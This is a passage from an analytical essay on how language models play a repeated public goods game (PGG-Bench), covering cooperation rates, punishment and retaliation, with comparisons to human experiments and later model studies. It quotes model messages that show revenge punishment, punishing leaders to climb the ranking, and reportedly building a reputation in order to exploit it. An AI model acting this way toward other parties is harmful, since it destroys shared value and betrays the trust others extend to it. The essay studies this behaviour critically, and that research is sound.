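| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
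| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini 3 models cooperate to build a reputation and then exploit it. He acknowledges that the Claude models may not apply backward reasoning to these games. Another possible explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 mostly copies its opponent's last move. It cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and under 5 percent of the time after its opponent defected. Such a player will keep cooperating in round ten if its opponent cooperated in round nine, whether or not it values cooperation.

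The choice of opponents also affects the comparison. The larger models, including every Claude model in the table, played only against scripted strategies such as "always cooperate", with one trial per combination. Smaller models such as GPT-5 Nano also played against one another. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in about 72 percent of the rounds that Affonso used to measure its responses, compared with about 31 percent for GPT-5 Nano's opponents (computed). Part of the gap between the two models could therefore come from their opponents. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so most of the gap probably comes from the models themselves.

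Reasoning made little difference in the three pairs that Affonso tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 and 26.5 percent of the time. DeepSeek R1, which contributed the least in PGG-Bench, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0. The large gaps of early 2025 do not appear in every model or every set of games.

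Cooperation also changed sharply between releases from the same developer. It rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, although it faced only scripted opponents. Because these changes are so large, the contribution levels of the 18 models in PGG-Bench are a poor guide to how their successors would play.

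## Punishment and retaliation

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment kept contributions high until the last round. The models in PGG-Bench also used it to retaliate and to lower the score of whoever was ahead.

### What a punishment costs

A player can spend up to 10 tokens per round to remove three times as many from one other player, but Mazur caps the loss at half of the target's balance after the fund has paid out or 100 tokens, whichever is less. When this cap reduces the loss, the punisher gets its unused tokens back. For example, QwQ-32B planned to spend 10 tokens to punish a leader with 42. That would remove 30 tokens, but the cap limits the loss to 21, which takes only 7 tokens.

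One punisher can remove at most 30 tokens, so the limit of 100 can matter only if it applies to the total a player loses to several punishers. Without that limit, four players who each spend 10 tokens to punish the same player would remove 120. Mazur does not explain how punishments of the same player combine, so this reading is an inference. If the half-balance limit applied to each punishment separately, two punishers could take every token from any player with 60 or fewer.

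Suppose one contributor in the earlier example round spends 5 tokens to punish the free-rider:

| Player | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free-rider | 32 | 17 |
| Punisher | 22 | 17 |
| Each of the other three contributors | 22 | 22 |

The free-rider would have had 26 tokens if it had contributed 10, so free-riding left it 9 tokens worse off. But the punisher is tied with it for last place, and the three contributors who didn't punish share the lead. Each contributor therefore does best if somebody else punishes. Game theorists call players who leave punishment to others second-order free-riders.

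The contributors can avoid this problem by sharing the cost. If each of the four spends 1 token, the free-rider drops to 20 and each contributor has 21. This may be why so many of the messages call for joint punishment.

Punishment also weakens as balances grow. A player gains 0.68 tokens for each token it keeps out of the fund, so a loss of 30 tokens cancels the gain from withholding about 44 (computed). No player has that many tokens to withhold in the first round. A player with 300 tokens gains 204 by withholding all of them, and four punishers could not take that much away. In Zurich, by contrast, each punishment point reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent, so the penalty grew with those earnings.

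### Why the models punished

In many messages, players threatened free-riders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told three players to "contribute $10 this round or face punishment", and o1 said it would punish "anyone who fails to contribute $10 again". Enforcement could be strict enough that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning complained of being severely punished for contributing just one token less.

Other messages are about revenge. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "P3 started it! I'm just evening the score". Gemini 2.0 Pro responded to an attack by announcing that it would contribute nothing and "punish you back". This kind of response hurts the group by destroying tokens and shrinking the fund.

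Players also punished whoever was ahead. Gemini 2.0 Flash told one player that it had punished them "because you have the most money". In a final round, o1 urged three others to help it "dethrone the leader, and finish on top together".

In the last round, the threat of punishment can still affect contributions, but the punishment itself comes too late to deter anyone. It can change the ranking, though, because each token spent removes three from the target. If the leader has 60 tokens, the runner-up 50 and everyone else 30, the runner-up can spend 6 tokens punishing the leader and win by 44 to 42. GPT-4.5 Preview once warned that punishing "reduces your final standing", but punishing the leader can improve a close runner-up's standing.

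Some players punished, or threatened to punish, others for contributing a lot. Gemini 2.0 Pro planned to "contribute nothing, and punish the highest contributor", and QwQ-32B made similar threats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said it had punished a player "for overcontributing which disrupts group stability". Such punishment makes no sense as a way to raise contributions, but it could improve the punisher's rank if the highest contributor is also the richest player. This is plausible because only a rich player can contribute many tokens.

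The messages are weak evidence of the reason for each decision. The free-rider in the example round is also the leader, so a player who wants to win can punish it and claim to be acting out of fairness. Because the messages were selected, they also cannot show how common each motive was.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had teams of three people make joint decisions and analysed what the teammates said to one another. They found that punishment and retaliation were mainly emotional responses. These conversations are better evidence of motives than the models' messages, because the teammates were talking to reach a decision, while the models were addressing their rivals.

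### How much the models punished

Gemini 2.0 Flash spent an average of 20 percent of its tokens per round on punishment, while several other models spent about 1 percent. A player that spends a fifth of its balance needs 25 percent growth from the fund to stay level, which requires the group to contribute about 42 percent of its tokens (computed). Mazur blames this aggression for the collapse of Gemini 2.0 Flash's balance in later rounds.

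The retaliation rate measures how often a model punishes a player who punished it in the previous round. It was 39 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 Preview and 2.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that punished one of its four opponents at random every round would punish any given player who had punished it 25 percent of the time, so chance alone does not explain the highest rates.

Mazur warns that frequent retaliation can start cycles of punishment that leave everyone poorer. That may have happened in individual games, but the averages do not show it. The two models with the highest retaliation rates finished with 170 and 149 tokens on average, compared with about 124 for all models. Retaliation also has no clear link to rank. GPT-4.5 Preview and Llama 3.3 70B have retaliation rates at opposite extremes, yet are next to each other on the leaderboard with almost the same rating.

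Punishment more than doubled without public messages, but the retaliation rate hardly changed. This suggests that messages prevented many first attacks but did not make victims more forgiving. Part of the increase in punishment may reflect lower balances, since the same spending is a larger share of a smaller total.

### Did punishment deter free-riding?

Mazur concludes that punishment deters free-riding "to some extent", especially when players aim it at persistent free-riders. He adds that DeepSeek R1 often kept contributing little despite punishment.

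The messages give mixed evidence on whether punishment encourages cooperation. After one punishment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it had "learned my lesson" and would return to contributing 10 tokens. Elsewhere, it wrote that after repeated punishment "I see no benefit in cooperating further".

Mazur describes no version of the game without punishment, so we can't tell from his results whether punishment raised or lowered contributions. To find out, he would need to run the same models with the same prompts but without the fourth step. He could also use the game logs to check whether low contributors gave more in the round after a punishment, as Fehr and Gächter reported for people, but he does not publish that comparison. In the games without messages, contributions fell even though players punished more, so punishment alone was not enough to sustain contributions.

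### When punishment fails among people

Punishment does not always raise contributions among people either. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. As in PGG-Bench, each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in some of the cities.

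| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment clearly raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. Much of the difference between cities came from antisocial punishment (punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher). Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Low contributors in those cities also responded less to punishment, perhaps because contributing more would not protect them. One Gemini 2.0 Flash player's stated reason for contributing nothing was "I'm being punished regardless."

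Herrmann and colleagues suggest revenge as a likely motive for antisocial punishment, along with a desire to have more than others. PGG-Bench strengthens both motives, because players know who punished them, which the students did not, and their goal is a high rank. This should lead to more antisocial punishment than the students' rules would, but Mazur does not report how much there was.

Retaliation can also discourage people from punishing. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, found that cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders once players could punish back. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

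An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), gives more detail for groups that changed every round. In a control session without retaliation, punishment raised average contributions from 6.9 to 10.4 tokens out of 20. In the three sessions with retaliation, the average rose only from 3.6 to 5.0. (These are averages of the session figures. The draft gives the second number as 3.77, which does not match its own sessions.)

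Players in that experiment received new numbers every round, so feuds could not continue from one round to the next. In PGG-Bench a feud can last all game, and the damage carries over between rounds. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied people in a game where earnings also carried over. Groups that punished cautiously did well, but heavy early punishment often provoked retaliation and led to poor long-run results.

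### Later experiments with models

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf made the comparison that PGG-Bench lacks. He tested small models with freely downloadable weights in groups of four, with 20 new points per round and a return of 0.4. Punishment again removed three points for each point spent.

Final-round contributions with and without punishment could be compared for nine models. Punishment lowered contributions in four of them, by up to 53 percent of the points each player received. Contributions tended to fall more in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

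These results are a reason not to assume that models respond to punishment as people do, but they do not show that punishment always backfires. Without punishment, five of the 11 models were already contributing at least 89 percent of their points in the final round, which left little room for improvement. Contributions in human groups usually decline without punishment, so punishment has more to prevent. The correlation could also arise if falling contributions provoked more punishment. Bin Tareaf cautions that his results do not establish how frontier models behave.

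Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 with Herrmann and colleagues' design. Punishment lowered contributions in this study too, and it was often antisocial, although the largest model tended to target free-riders. The models showed almost no tendency to retaliate, unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 Preview in PGG-Bench.

Two papers from November 2026 found the opposite effect on contributions. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a model while it trained on rewards for collective results. In a public goods game without punishment, its contributions peaked at 81 percent and then fell to 31 percent as training continued. With punishment, they stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. In an example from *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished one another in every run, and final contributions were always higher than without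 punishment. After the first punishments, contributions stayed higher without further punishment. This is a single example that the paper presents as a success, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

The effect of punishment seems to depend heavily on the model and its training. Mazur's claim of partial deterrence is plausible for some of his 18 models, but given the later experiments, it is risky to assume it holds for all of them.

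### Alternatives to punishment

Language models do not necessarily choose this kind of punishment when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules for three simulated environments, including a public goods game where punishment cost the same as in PGG-Bench. In 30 runs, they never proposed that players pay to punish one another. Instead, they proposed penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. Herrmann and colleagues similarly see the damage from antisocial punishment as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state.

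Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four other ways to support cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and can respond to what the others did before.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's past actions. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them, following a plan that everyone knows in advance.
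- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

They tested these methods in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is what players earn if nobody cooperates, and 1 is what they earn if everyone does. The last column gives results from a simulated population in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

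| Method | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, without them | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain because the gap between repetition and mediation is smaller than repetition's margin of error. But every method led to better results than having none, in which case the newer models almost always defected. Selection then made the differences between repetition, mediation and contracts negligible, because models that cooperated under these rules also earned more.

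Reputation worked worst, even though it gave the players useful information. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They may have failed to account for how rewarding cooperation could encourage more of it.

Contracts avoid two weaknesses of punishment in PGG-Bench. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game, a player gains half a point by free-riding. A contract can require any free-rider to give the others more than that, which makes contributing the better choice before anyone acts. Nobody has to volunteer to give up points to punish a free-rider, and the free-rider's points go to other players instead of being destroyed. Of the contracts that models proposed in this game, 94 percent made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

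Repetition in *CoopEval* had no known last round, unlike in PGG-Bench. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another.

Any of these methods might fail under Mazur's scoring by rank, because a model playing only to finish first would have no reason to accept a contract that leaves everyone equally rich.
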